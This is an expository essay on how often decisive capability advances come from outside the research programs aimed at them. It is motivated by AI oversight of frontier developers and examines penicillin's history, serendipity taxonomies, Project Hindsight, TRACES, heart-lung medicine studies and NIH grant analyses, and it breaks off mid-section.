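# How often decisive capability advances come from outside the research programs aimed at them

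## What counts as coming from outside

People who study science and technology have long disagreed about where important advances come from. Some advances come from programs set up to produce them. Others come from work with a different purpose, from another discipline, or from a laboratory that nobody considered a contender. Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, wrote in 1945 that pertinent discoveries "often come from remote and unexpected sources", and used this to argue against tying public research to specific goals. The physicist J. D. Bernal had argued in 1939 that society could and should direct research to its needs. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, observes that defenders of undirected science tend to assume both that lucky discoveries are common and that such discoveries favor undirected science, and considers neither assumption safe.

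The dispute matters in practice to anyone who forecasts or oversees artificial intelligence. Much of that work concentrates on a few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Regulators usually identify them by revenue or by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Watching these companies makes sense if the next large gain comes from them doing more of what they already do, but less sense if it comes from an *algorithmic innovation*, a change of method that gives more capability for the same training compute, made in a small university group or a neighboring science. The problem would be worse if the innovation replaced the *paradigm*, the basic approach a field builds on. In today's AI that is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. How seriously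 to take these possibilities depends partly on how often decisive advances have come from outside before, and counting those cases requires first deciding what "outside" means.

### Four senses of "outside"

An *aimed program* is a funded or organized research effort whose stated goal is the advance in question. A *decisive advance* is a step without which the capability would not have arrived when it did. Small improvements do not qualify, and neither does a step that a second team would have taken a few months later. (Sociologists call a discovery that two or more teams make independently a *multiple*, and one that only a single person or team makes a *singleton*.)

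An advance is *outside by aim* if it came from work aimed at something else. It is *outside by field* if the people who made it had trained or worked in another discipline. It is *outside by organization* if their group was not among the recognized leaders, and *outside the watch* if no forecaster or regulator was tracking the group.

An advance can easily be outside in some of the four senses and inside in others. In the 1990s the drug company Pfizer was developing a treatment for angina when its clinical trials showed a different effect, and the drug became Viagra. That advance was outside by aim and inside in every other sense, since a large drug company made it in its own field, in trials of the kind that regulators follow. Barry Marshall's work on stomach ulcers is nearly the reverse. Marshall, a junior hospital doctor, was trying to grow the bacterium that he and the pathologist Robin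 Warren suspected of causing stomach disease, so he was inside by aim. But neither man was an established gastroenterologist, and those who were established were so hard to convince that Marshall experimented on himself.

### Penicillin, step by step

Penicillin is the standard example of an advance from outside, and it tests the definitions well because whether it counts as one changes over the course of its development. A research program aimed at finding drugs against bacterial infection already existed in the 1920s. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich had started it and named it chemotherapy. His method was to take a chemical with some activity, make derivatives of it and test each one. Gaynes (2017) recounts in *The Discovery of Penicillin* that this method produced Salvarsan and a close relative, both for syphilis, and that for twenty years doctors had no other chemotherapy for bacterial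 infections.

Alexander Fleming had no part in that program. In 1928 he was a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, growing staphylococcus bacteria, when a mold contaminated one of his plates and the colonies around it turned transparent. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) described the work as "a purely academic bacteriological problem" with no connection to molds or antiseptics. By that account, the observation came from outside research aimed at the advance. It also came from outside the leading organizations, since a hospital bacteriology laboratory was not a leader in making drugs. And it came from outside the work people were watching. Fleming published in 1929 and suggested a medical use, but "few people paid any attention".

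Whether Fleming was an outsider is less clear when judged by field. Ehrlich's chemotherapy relied on chemistry, and Fleming blamed his failure to concentrate penicillin on his group being bacteriologists, not chemists, which suggests he was an outsider if the field is chemistry. But if the field is the study of infection, he was well inside it. In 1927 he was the obvious choice to write the staphylococcus chapter for the standard reference work, according to Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* (2025).

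About ten years later, the biochemist Ernst Chain found Fleming's paper, and he and Howard Florey, who ran the pathology school at Oxford, began studying the mold. Their aim is hard to classify. Innovation Intelligence's *Miracle mould*, a profile of Florey, describes him as "not thinking much" about relieving human suffering while he experimented, but his funding application mentioned a possible therapeutic value. In 1940 the team showed that penicillin protected mice against deadly streptococci. In February 1941 they gave it to a policeman with a spreading infection, who improved remarkably but died after the supply ran out.

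The American wartime penicillin program was deliberate. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes how the Committee on Medical Research, part of the war-research office that Bush headed, brought companies and government scientists together in October 1941. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling that the laboratory had been trying to find a use for. In 1943 the War Production Board looked into more than 175 companies and chose 21 for the program. American output rose from 21 billion units that year to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. All of this was inside by aim, organization and watch, but some of the gain came from outside by field, because the Peoria staff were specialists in fermenting farm products.

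Even then, British monitoring of who could make penicillin had a gap, because the British wrongly assumed that Fleming's mold was the scarce ingredient. Their agents tried to find out where he had sent cultures of it, and Florey believed that nobody in Germany could make penicillin without it. Gaynes describes how a yeast company at Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, made penicillin from a different strain, under a code name, while keeping its German guard supplied with gin.

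Whether penicillin came from outside depends on which step was decisive, which is disputed. In his Nobel lecture *Penicillin*, given the same day as Fleming's, Florey (1945) gave little credit to observation itself. Scientists had been describing how microbes inhibit one another since the 1880s, and their papers made many suggestions for using the effect to treat patients. In Florey's view, hardly anything came of this work because the chemistry was poor, and he called collaboration between chemists and biologists "the crucial point". By that reasoning, the decisive step came at Oxford.

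The case for dating the advance to 1928 is that Fleming's mold was unusual. Florey reported that nearly all the antibiotics known by 1945 were too toxic to use as drugs. Gaynes notes that when the mycologist Charles Thom went through his collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains, only one other made penicillin. Without Fleming's plate, the Oxford team might well have applied its methods to a toxic compound. But if the capability in question is enough penicillin to treat an army, the decisive step came from the American program aimed at it, not from London or Oxford. Anyone calculating the percentage of advances that came from outside has to choose among London, Oxford and America or split penicillin into several entries, and that choice changes the result.

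### Serendipity is not the same as being outside by aim

*Serendipity* is an unexpected finding that someone recognizes as valuable and pursues. Yaqub collected 118 supposed cases, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, and sorted them by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and by what kind of problem the finding solved.

| Type | The search | What the finding solved | Example | Outside by aim? |
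|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a defined problem | A different problem | In 1943 investigators checking whether an explosion was an enemy attack noticed low white blood cell counts in soldiers exposed to mustard gas; cancer chemotherapy followed | Yes |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, accidentally let rubber and sulfur touch a hot stove | No |
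| Bushian | No particular problem | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, tasted something sweet on his hands: saccharin | Yes |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 and a film inside held the pieces together; he later heard of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass | Yes |

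Goodyear's case shows why lucky discoveries should be distinguished from outside ones. His discovery was as lucky as any of the others, but he made it while working alone in a program aimed at that goal. The moldy cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market that gave the wartime penicillin program its most productive strain was also an inside advance, because the laboratory was collecting samples from around the world to find such strains. Counting lucky discoveries would therefore misclassify some inside advances as outside ones. It would also miss outside advances that involved no luck. At Oxford, for example, the biochemist Edward Abraham removed impurities from penicillin with column chromatography, a new way of separating mixtures that other chemists had deliberately developed for other purposes.

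The types are also less stable than they appear in the table. Yaqub points out that an observer who saw only the moment at the stove would class Goodyear as Bushian, but the ten years before it make him Mertonian. Teflon was Stephanian at first, because it was a by-product of a search for a refrigerant and had no use that justified its price. It became Walpolian when the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas. Fahlberg's open-ended study of sugar looks more targeted once one learns that a sugar importer backed it.

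Yaqub does not assign penicillin to a type. On Fleming's account, it would be Walpolian or Bushian, depending on whether his staphylococcus work counts as a defined problem. But that account is open to doubt. Penicillin kills bacteria by stopping them from building cell walls as they grow, so it does almost nothing to colonies that have already formed. Scientists who added the mold or the drug to fully grown plates could not reproduce what Fleming said he saw. His first notebook entry on the mold, dated October 30, eight weeks after the supposed discovery, records a planned experiment.

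Blake sets out two explanations. The bacteriologist Ronald Hare proposed that mold and bacteria reached the plate at about the same time, that Fleming never put the plate in an incubator, and that a cold spell let the mold grow first. Hare reproduced the plate under those conditions and found the cold spell in the weather records for 1928. The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed instead that Fleming was looking for new sources of lysozyme, an antibacterial substance he had earlier found in tears and egg white. Blake prefers the second explanation, chiefly because it requires far less luck, and concludes that penicillin would then be an accident "of a lesser order". Fleming would have been looking for one substance that destroys bacteria and found another, which is close to the Mertonian row and would make penicillin a much weaker example of an advance from outside by aim. The evidence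 will probably never settle which explanation is right.

### Two frequencies that people confuse

The *outside share* is the fraction of decisive advances that came from outside. The *outside yield* is the fraction of outside efforts that produce a decisive advance. The two are easy to confuse and can differ enormously.

Take some invented numbers. A field sees 10 decisive advances in a given period, 6 from outside and 4 from aimed programs, so the outside share is 60 percent. Over the same period there were 50 aimed programs and 10,000 outside efforts that might conceivably have led somewhere. The outside yield is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06 percent. The aimed programs succeeded 4 times in 50, which is 8 percent. Any one aimed program was about 130 times as likely to deliver as any one outside effort, and most of the advances came from outside anyway, because outside efforts were 200 times as numerous.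 In general:

odds that an advance came from outside = (outside efforts ÷ aimed programs) × (outside yield ÷ aimed yield)

Here that is 200 × 0.0075, or 1.5 to 1, which is the 60 percent again.

A forecaster who wants to know whether to expect surprises needs the outside share, which is the fraction of decisive advances that come from outside. A funder or regulator deciding whether one obscure laboratory deserves attention needs the outside yield, which is the fraction of outside projects that produce such an advance. Nearly every obscure project fails, so even if great advances often come from obscure projects, that is no reason to bet on a particular one. Their high failure rate also doesn't show that the next big advance will come from a famous project.

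Penicillin suggests how small the yield from outside can be. Fleming told his Nobel audience that an observant clinical bacteriologist could hardly get through a week without seeing one microbe hold back another. Across every hospital laboratory over several decades, that adds up to a very large number of chance observations, from which medicine got one great drug. Nobody can calculate a proper rate, because nobody recorded the observations that went nowhere. Almost every estimate of the outside yield has this problem, since it divides recorded successes by a guessed total.

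### What hindsight does to the record

Copeland (2019) argues in *On Serendipity in Science* that researchers can call a finding serendipitous only after it has proved valuable. Copeland's best illustration is a case that the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox reconstructed in 1958. Two scientists, Thomas and Kellner, independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears went floppy after doses of the enzyme papain. Both found this odd and worth pursuing. Thomas eventually followed it up and made a discovery about cartilage, while Kellner went on to other research. Barber and Fox found no real difference between the original observations. The differences came afterward, and the obstacles they described were ordinary ones, such as a shortage of rabbits. Kellner's observation belongs in the denominator of the outside yield, but we know about it only because Thomas succeeded.

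Storytellers also choose which moment in a long process to call the discovery. With penicillin they chose Fleming's plate, partly because of newspaper coverage. Gaynes notes that Fleming talked to reporters in 1942, while Florey forbade his whole team to give interviews. The resulting legend doesn't always make the discovery an accident. In the children's version, which Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002) compare to a quest tale in *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, Fleming searches in vain for antibacterial agents until the spores drift in through the window. That version would make him an insider because he was looking for such agents, which contradicts his own testimony. Brunel University's *Myth about how science progresses is built on a misreading* has a different objection, to the impression that discovery is effortless and needs only an individual genius.

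Collections of anecdotes have the same problems. Merton wrote notes in his margins to check whether the stories people sent him were true, but he never managed to check most of them. Yaqub required only that a case be plausible, which is reasonable for building a taxonomy but useless for estimating a rate.

Other pressures make accidental discoveries look planned. Scientific papers present wandering investigations as orderly ones, and researchers may worry that admitting to luck will make them look less competent. Grant proposals have the opposite effect. Applicants state the goal most likely to win funding, so a result they half expected can look like a complete surprise on paper. Nobody has shown which distortion is larger.

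Part of the remedy is to choose the list of advances or projects before looking at the outcomes. Researchers who have tried this have found widely different rates, partly because they counted different things as coming from outside.

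## Tracing important advances back to their sources

The first large studies of this kind started from finished products and worked backward, asking at each step where the knowledge had come from. Government spending on research had grown quickly, and by the mid-1960s funders wanted evidence on the question. Sampat's *Taking Stock* records that the budget of the National Institutes of Health rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Cassius Van Slyke, the official who launched its grants program, had promised scientists freedom from direction, partly because he thought that researchers who departed from their plans often found more than those who followed them.

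### Weapons and civilian inventions

*Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the final report on a study that the Defense Department ordered in 1965. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 of the department's recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a navigation satellite, looking for science or technology that earlier equipment for the same job had lacked. When a team found some, it asked the current user where the idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on back to the originator. Each "event" in the chain was a novel idea and the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months per system and considered only work done since the Second World War. They documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

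The project called basic research *directed* if it began with someone's problem and reported back to the source of that problem, and *undirected* if it began with an observation and reported to the scientific community. The results favored aimed work. About 61 percent of all events had a specific systems requirement as their objective, and over 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. The department had also paid, directly or indirectly, for 95 percent of the knowledge it used, although it accounted for only about $10 billion of the $16 billion that government and industry had spent on such research. The 95 percent figure measures who funded the research, not what the researchers were trying to do.

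Even the 61 percent is less favorable to aimed programs than it looks, because the systems requirement behind an idea may not have come from the system that ended up using it, and over 80 percent of the events were used in more than one weapon. Four bodies of science mattered to an especially large number of systems: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of the research behind each of them was independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew the weapon designers' problems in detail. Much of this research was outside the programs aimed at a better missile but inside those aimed at better guidance or a better amplifier.

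The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also found that many important scientific contributions came from people their contemporaries did not recognize as experts. In a sample of these cases, the researcher and his peers all knew what the others were trying but disagreed sharply about which approach had merit. The researcher who proved right broke with the group, moved away and found new funding. These researchers were organizational outsiders, but a forecaster could have learned about their work by asking any of their rivals. The forecaster would then have had to decide whether to believe the rivals' low opinion of it.

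The National Science Foundation, which mainly funded undirected science, expressed concern about how little credit a draft of Hindsight's 1966 preview gave to basic research, and the Defense Department rewrote that passage. The foundation also commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, published in 1968 as TRACES.

TRACES followed the history of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen inert solid so that chemists can study them. Its researchers went as far back as the 1850s. For ferrites, the ceramic magnets in early computer memories, they started with crystal chemistry in 1895 and followed work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism up to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.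 They sorted the events in these histories by motive. *Non-mission* research sought understanding without special regard to use, *mission-oriented* research sought information for a specific application, and a third category covered prototypes and engineering design. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission.

### How the choices produced opposite answers

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. In TRACES, 70 percent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. Hindsight covered only postwar events, a window of about 20 years, so these figures allow a rough estimate of what TRACES would have found with the same limit.

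Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission. A 20-year window would remove 70 percent of those, leaving 21. If the other 30 events were all spread over time like the mission-oriented ones, about 19 would remain, and the non-mission share would fall from 70 percent to 53 percent. If all 30 fell inside the window, the share would fall to 41 percent. The window alone therefore reduces a large majority to roughly half. That is still higher than Hindsight's result, so other choices must have mattered too.

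Hindsight and TRACES had different starting points. Hindsight counted only what a new system had and its predecessor lacked, so it left out any science that both relied on. Its final report acknowledges that someone ignorant of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids was unlikely to have invented the transistor, but wave mechanics could not count as an event because it predates 1945. TRACES began with new kinds of products and stopped once they had been introduced. That design would have excluded Minuteman II, an upgrade of an existing missile, for which about 60 percent of the events occurred after development had begun.

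The two studies also classified work differently. Hindsight classed the development of a new material, or the first demonstration that a new concept worked, as technology. TRACES had no comparably detailed scheme and let the team for each innovation classify its events, so a team could have classed the same laboratory work as non-mission research.

Hindsight's short window is reasonable because, for each system, the teams found fewer events as they looked further back than about five years before development, which suggests a longer search would have added little. But the teams were looking for differences from the previous model, so they would naturally find mostly recent work. The project's leaders considered comparing a 1966 military radio with one from 1916 and judged that this would be much harder because almost every component had changed.

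Neither study weighted its events by importance. Hindsight counted the creation of the transistor, one of its few events from basic science, as one of 710 events, with the same weight as a modest improvement to a torpedo. For many weapons there may have been no decisive advance to find. In *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 summary for *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their most significant finding was that newer systems outperformed earlier ones largely because of the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10 percent of those innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system.

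The long window is a drawback for anyone trying to anticipate surprises, because non-mission events in TRACES were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. By the time the product was close, anyone in the field could have read most of that research. The scientists who did it were not aiming at the innovation, but a forecaster working a few years before the innovation could have been surprised only by how somebody used the research.

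### Heart and lung medicine

Project Hindsight impressed Congress, and medical scientists responded mostly with case histories they had chosen themselves. In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), Comroe and Dripps thought this was a weak reply. They had good anecdotes of their own, such as one about a scientist who developed freeze-drying in 1909 while measuring the water in steers' liver and muscle, long before the discovery of penicillin, which freeze-drying was later used to preserve. But they wanted a study, and two private funds and the National Heart and Lung Institute supported them.

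To avoid favoring basic research, they asked physicians and surgeons to name the clinical advances since 1945 that had done most for patients with heart and lung disease. Open heart surgery topped almost every list. For each of the top ten, they then asked what doctors had to know before the advance could work, and what somebody had to know before that. Open heart surgery requires a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood while the heart is stopped. The surgeon John Gibbon spent years building one, work plainly aimed at the surgery. But the machine was useless if the blood clotted, and Gibbon began in 1934, the year the anticoagulant heparin became available in pure, potent form. It had come from a basic physiological investigation of clotting.

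In this way they arrived at 25 bodies of knowledge for open heart surgery and about 150 for all ten advances. Consultants helped them identify some 3,000 scientific reports behind these. They planned to analyze the 500 most important, separating research directed at preventing or curing one disease from research that had no connection at the time with its later clinical use.

The results appeared in *Science* in 1976. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) gives the two main figures: 41 percent of the articles judged essential were not clinically oriented when the work was done, and 62 percent of the key articles came from basic research. Funders often cite the 62 percent, but it describes the kind of research, not its purpose, since a physiologist can do basic work on clotting in the hope of treating clots. The 41 percent comes closer to measuring how much of the research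 was not aimed at the advance it contributed to, but it is probably too low, because an article aimed at a different disease would still count as clinically oriented.

Both figures also describe articles, while the outside share concerns whole advances, and converting one to the other requires a judgment about what counts as an outside advance. Suppose an advance needs 25 independent steps, each with a 41 percent chance of coming from outside. The chance that every step came from inside is 0.59^25, or about two in a million. Almost all medical advances therefore came from outside if one indispensable outside step is enough, but an advance like this one usually came from inside if most of the steps have to be outside. Real steps are not independent, but correcting for that would not settle which rule to use.

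Tracing an advance to its sources also has no natural stopping point, because one can always ask what had to be known before. Comroe and Dripps traced the electrocardiogram back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752, which was not aimed at diagnosing heart attacks. Researchers who trace further back tend to find a higher percentage of contributions from outside, because fewer of the earlier contributors could have had the eventual use in mind.

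In 1987 Richard Smith criticized Comroe and Dripps's study as unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant and colleagues responded by trying to repeat the method on intensive care for newborns. They concluded that the method, as published, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) lists some of the obstacles. Comroe and Dripps had not made clear whose opinions they had surveyed, how they had assessed clinical advances, or what made an article a "key" one.

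The British team then designed a replacement. In a Delphi survey, which asks experts for their judgments over several rounds, a panel picked five important advances in newborn care. The team used publication databases to find and classify the research behind those advances. Only 2 to 21 percent of that research was basic. A study of the papers behind clinical guidelines similarly put basic research at 8 percent. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* reproduces the passage in which the team cites that study.

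The range of 2 to 21 percent is not a settled replacement for 62 percent. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their numbers, which come from a different branch of medicine and a different way of finding papers. The research they traced preceded the clinical advances by about 17 years, but other advances draw on much older work. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on how to judge the benefits of animal research, describes a trace of two recently approved drugs that counted only the most influential publications. The cancer drug ipilimumab rested mainly on 433 of them over 46 years, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor on 355 over 47 years, and many of these publications were basic research. If newborn care has similarly long roots, a search that mostly finds work from the last two decades would miss much of the basic research, for the same reason that Hindsight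 did.

The criticism of the original method is still valid. If a second team cannot tell how the first chose its key articles, the 62 percent figure is weak evidence, even if basic research matters as much as Comroe and Dripps believed.

### Whether new tools make discoveries predictable

Another way to avoid choosing where a chain begins is to treat each discovery as a single unit and ask what prompted it. Krauss (2026), in *Predictable serendipity*, did this for more than 750 major discoveries from all fields and periods. According to *Serendipity Revisited*, a blog post about the study, the sample contains all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 through 2022. The rest come from leading science textbooks and lists of the 100 greatest scientists. Selecting famous discoveries introduces its own bias, but nobody compiled these sources to support a claim about luck.

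About one in six of these discoveries involved a reported serendipitous moment. Readers of popular histories might expect a higher share, though the figure depends on what scientists chose to report. It also measures luck, not whether the research was aimed at the discovery, so the share of advances from outside the programs aimed at them could be well above or well below one in six.

Krauss's main argument is that lucky discoveries typically came soon after somebody began to use a powerful new tool. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube (a glass tube that carries current through thin gas) revealed X-rays, and gel diffusion (a technique for detecting reactions between antibodies and their targets) revealed the hepatitis B virus. The observers were often exploring and had not planned to find what they found, but other researchers with the same tool could have made the same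 discovery. Krauss concludes that new methods help to predict discoveries, including those that people call serendipitous, and that societies could speed up discovery by deliberately building tools.

If this is right, it helps forecasters predict when a discovery will happen much more than where. Imagine a new instrument certain to produce a major discovery within five years. If three observatories own one, a forecaster can name the likely sources. If 200 laboratories own one and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 200 chance, so the forecaster knows roughly when to expect the discovery but hardly anything about where. The two halves of Krauss's argument therefore affect forecasts in opposite ways. When more researchers could make a discovery, a forecaster can be more confident that somebody will make it soon but is less able to say who.

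It is easier to know where to watch for advances that depend on scarce and expensive tools, because the tools' owners are few and easy to identify. Even then, the field that makes a discovery may not be the one it changes. Röntgen found X-rays while studying the electrical nature of matter. Someone tracking discharge tubes in the 1890s would have correctly watched physics laboratories, but would have had no particular reason to expect a change in medicine.

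Which of the tool's owners sees something new may not depend only on chance. *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, an essay in Nautilus, suggests, without claiming to prove it, that unknown scientists see further than eminent ones, who are confined by prior knowledge and established methods. If so, a forecaster who watched only the most eminent owners of a new tool would miss the people more likely to find something new with it.

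New tools explain some steps in the development of penicillin better than others. They do little to explain Fleming's famous observation in 1928, since culture plates were already ordinary equipment and any bacteriologist could have had a moldy one in any of the preceding decades. They do help explain why a usable drug arrived around 1940, because the Oxford purification depended partly on column chromatography, which was then a new technique.

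A forecaster also needs to know how often a new tool leads to a great discovery, which can't be worked out from the share of great discoveries that followed a new tool. Suppose that 90 of 100 discoveries each followed a different new tool, but that scientists introduced 9,000 new tools over the same period. A given tool would then have a 1 percent chance of leading to one of the discoveries. The total number of tools can't be learned from a sample of successful discoveries. It is also not always clear in advance which tools are powerful, since a tool may be called powerful because it produced a discovery.

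### The failures that never enter the count

Every study that starts from success has the same gap. A careful backward trace can show that an advance depended on a particular piece of work, and what the people who did that work were trying to achieve. Hindsight's staff could say with some confidence that a given missile used a given idea, and that a given laboratory had developed the idea for a different purpose. But they examined only research that somebody had used, and the final report acknowledges the risk of serious omissions. Projects that led nowhere are missing, both directed and undirected, so nobody can calculate the yield of either kind. Undirected science could be a very good investment or a very poor one even when a trace attributes 70 percent of events to it.

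Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues instead followed research forward, starting with 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic-science journals. Each article clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* reports that by 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in published randomized trials, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use, and one was in wide use. A historian who traced that one treatment back to its basic-science article might reasonably credit basic science without ever coming across the other 100 articles.

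Articles with an industry author were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans, and those with industry support were about three times as likely. Companies may have helped the work along or been good at choosing which work to join.

These articles still cannot show how often research produces important advances it was not aimed at, because they all announced a medical use and the study checked only whether that use arrived. One of the 100 disappointments may have led to something valuable that nobody had promised. Finding such cases requires a list of projects made before the results came in, a record of each project's purpose, and a search for effects far from that purpose.

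## Comparing what projects aimed at with what they produced

Public grant records come close to supplying all three. Scientists applying for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have to describe the work before doing it, the agency keeps the description, and the resulting papers acknowledge the grant. Researchers can therefore compare the plan with the result for thousands of ordinary projects, including many that no historian would study. The agency long had no standard way of recording what each grant was for. At Congress's request, the NIH has since 2008 sorted its grants into public categories covering diseases, conditions and research areas. The number of categories grew from 212 at the start to 293 by 2024.

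### Grants and the papers that came out of them

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, compared 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 with the papers that resulted. The NIH had assigned each grant an average of about six categories. The team called a paper's category *unexpected* if the NIH had not assigned that category to the paper's grant.

The NIH categorizes only grants, so the team had to categorize the papers. They trained 11 machine-learning algorithms on the grants' abstracts and NIH-assigned categories, and kept the one that did best. It gives a word more weight if the word is frequent in an abstract and rare in others, and uses these weights to assign categories. The team then ran it on the papers' abstracts.

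To measure the algorithm's accuracy, they held back a tenth of the grant abstracts during training and compared its categories for them with the NIH's. It scored 74 percent on a measure that combines how many of the assigned categories are right with how many of the right categories get assigned. An established program that assigns subject headings to medical texts scores between 56 and 65 percent on the same measure. But the test used grant abstracts, which describe planned research, and the algorithm was meant for the abstracts of papers, which report results.

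A small manual check addressed that gap. The team took 40 random grants that focused on a disease, picked one paper from each and shuffled the abstracts. Two experts then assigned every abstract to diseases in a different system, the International Classification of Diseases. Two abstracts fitted no disease, which left 38 pairs. The algorithm had found an unexpected disease in 19 of them, and the experts agreed in 18 cases. In the other 19 pairs, the experts found an unexpected disease in 4. The experts therefore counted 22 crossings and the algorithm 19. In this sample, the algorithm missed 4 crossings and wrongly reported 1. The check did not cover categories other than diseases, such as nanotechnology.

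Some of the NIH's categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", are so similar that a move between them is hardly a change of direction. The team therefore merged the categories into 32 groups, based on which ones tended to appear together on grants, and repeated the analysis. They also estimated the effect of the algorithm's mistakes by deleting each unexpected category with a probability equal to the algorithm's error rate for it and recounting.

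| Measure | All categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, allowing for the algorithm's errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| The same, allowing for the algorithm's errors | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with no category in common with the grant | 13% | 11% |

The 70 percent and the 13 percent describe the same papers. Supporters of Vannevar Bush's position can cite the first figure. Supporters of his opponent, Senator Harley Kilgore, who wanted research tied to social and economic goals, can cite the second, because it means that 87 percent of papers stayed at least partly on target. The gap is large because most papers have several categories, and a single new one is enough to include a paper in the 70 percent. If a paper has five categories, each with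 a 20 percent chance of being new, the chance that at least one is new is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, even though on average four-fifths of its categories would match the grant.

Shared funding probably raises the figures further. The team counted 1,251,826 pairs of a grant and a paper, but only 715,961 different papers, so the average paper acknowledged about 1.75 of the grants in the sample. A diabetes paper that acknowledges both a diabetes grant and a cancer grant could fit the first grant's description exactly and still count as unexpected for the second. Papers from the R01, the NIH's main grant for individual projects, were about 6 percentage points less likely than others to have an unexpected category, as one would expect if many papers acknowledge large center and training grants whose descriptions they don't match.

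The most cited papers did not depart noticeably more from their projects' aims than other papers did. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10, 5 or 1 percent of papers, their main results changed by at most 1.4 percent. If important findings came disproportionately from research aimed elsewhere, one might have expected a larger change.

The sample includes ordinary successes but not complete failures, because the team dropped grants that produced no usable papers. The average paper also appeared only 3.4 years after its grant began, which is too soon to see most of the uses others would eventually make of the work.

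### Targeted calls and disease funding

Much of the NIH's money goes to proposals that scientists think up themselves. The agency also issues *requests for applications*, which set aside money for a narrowly defined area, often because Congress wants more work on some problem. These calls accounted for 2 percent of NIH grants in 1985 and more than 25 percent in 2015. Aslan and colleagues found that papers from targeted calls were about 4 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, after adjusting for grant size and other differences. Among R01 grants alone, the difference was about 3 points. These results run against critics' long-standing argument that targeting sacrifices unplanned discoveries.

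This difference is small and may not be an effect of the targeting. Applicants may stretch a description of their usual work to fit the call and then publish on their usual subject, which would make their papers look unexpected even though their research had not changed direction. The calls also have different origins. Some come from disease advocates and their allies in Congress, and others from NIH managers who want to support unconventional science that ordinary peer review tends to reject. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that narrow calls keep scientists on topic. Two other measures of applied research fit the traditional view better. Grants focused on a disease and grants for clinical research both led to papers with a lower share of unexpected categories, by about 1 to 4 points.

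Research funded for one disease also often leads to papers about another. Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, examined 337,573 pairs of grants and papers across four diseases and found that in most pairs the paper was about a different disease from the grant. The frequency and direction of these spillovers differed somewhat between well-funded and poorly funded diseases. The team concluded that more money for neglected diseases is necessary but may not be enough to align research with health needs, since some of it will produce papers about something else.

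The same year, Yaqub, Coburn and Moore published a study of HIV funding. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn cites all three 2024 studies as showing that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. "Advances" is too strong a word, at least for the two studies described earlier, because they classified publications by subject, and a paper classified under another disease can do very little for patients with that disease.

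Coburn also interviewed 21 biomedical researchers about why their projects had changed direction between grant and publication. Almost all of them mentioned serendipity, and several said that failure had been a source of it. They also described changes that weren't caused by a surprising result. For example, institutions moved malaria researchers onto COVID, and new collaborators brought data and expertise that opened up other questions. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Any of these changes, including reassignments ordered by an institution, could appear in the data as an unexpected category.

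### From grants to patents

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced NIH money beyond papers, which are still a long way from treatments, to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. They matched grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the patents that cited them, regardless of the disease or how long it took. They assigned each grant to the disease area of the NIH institute that funded it, such as the National Cancer Institute, and each patent to the area of the institute that had funded the largest number of the papers it cited.

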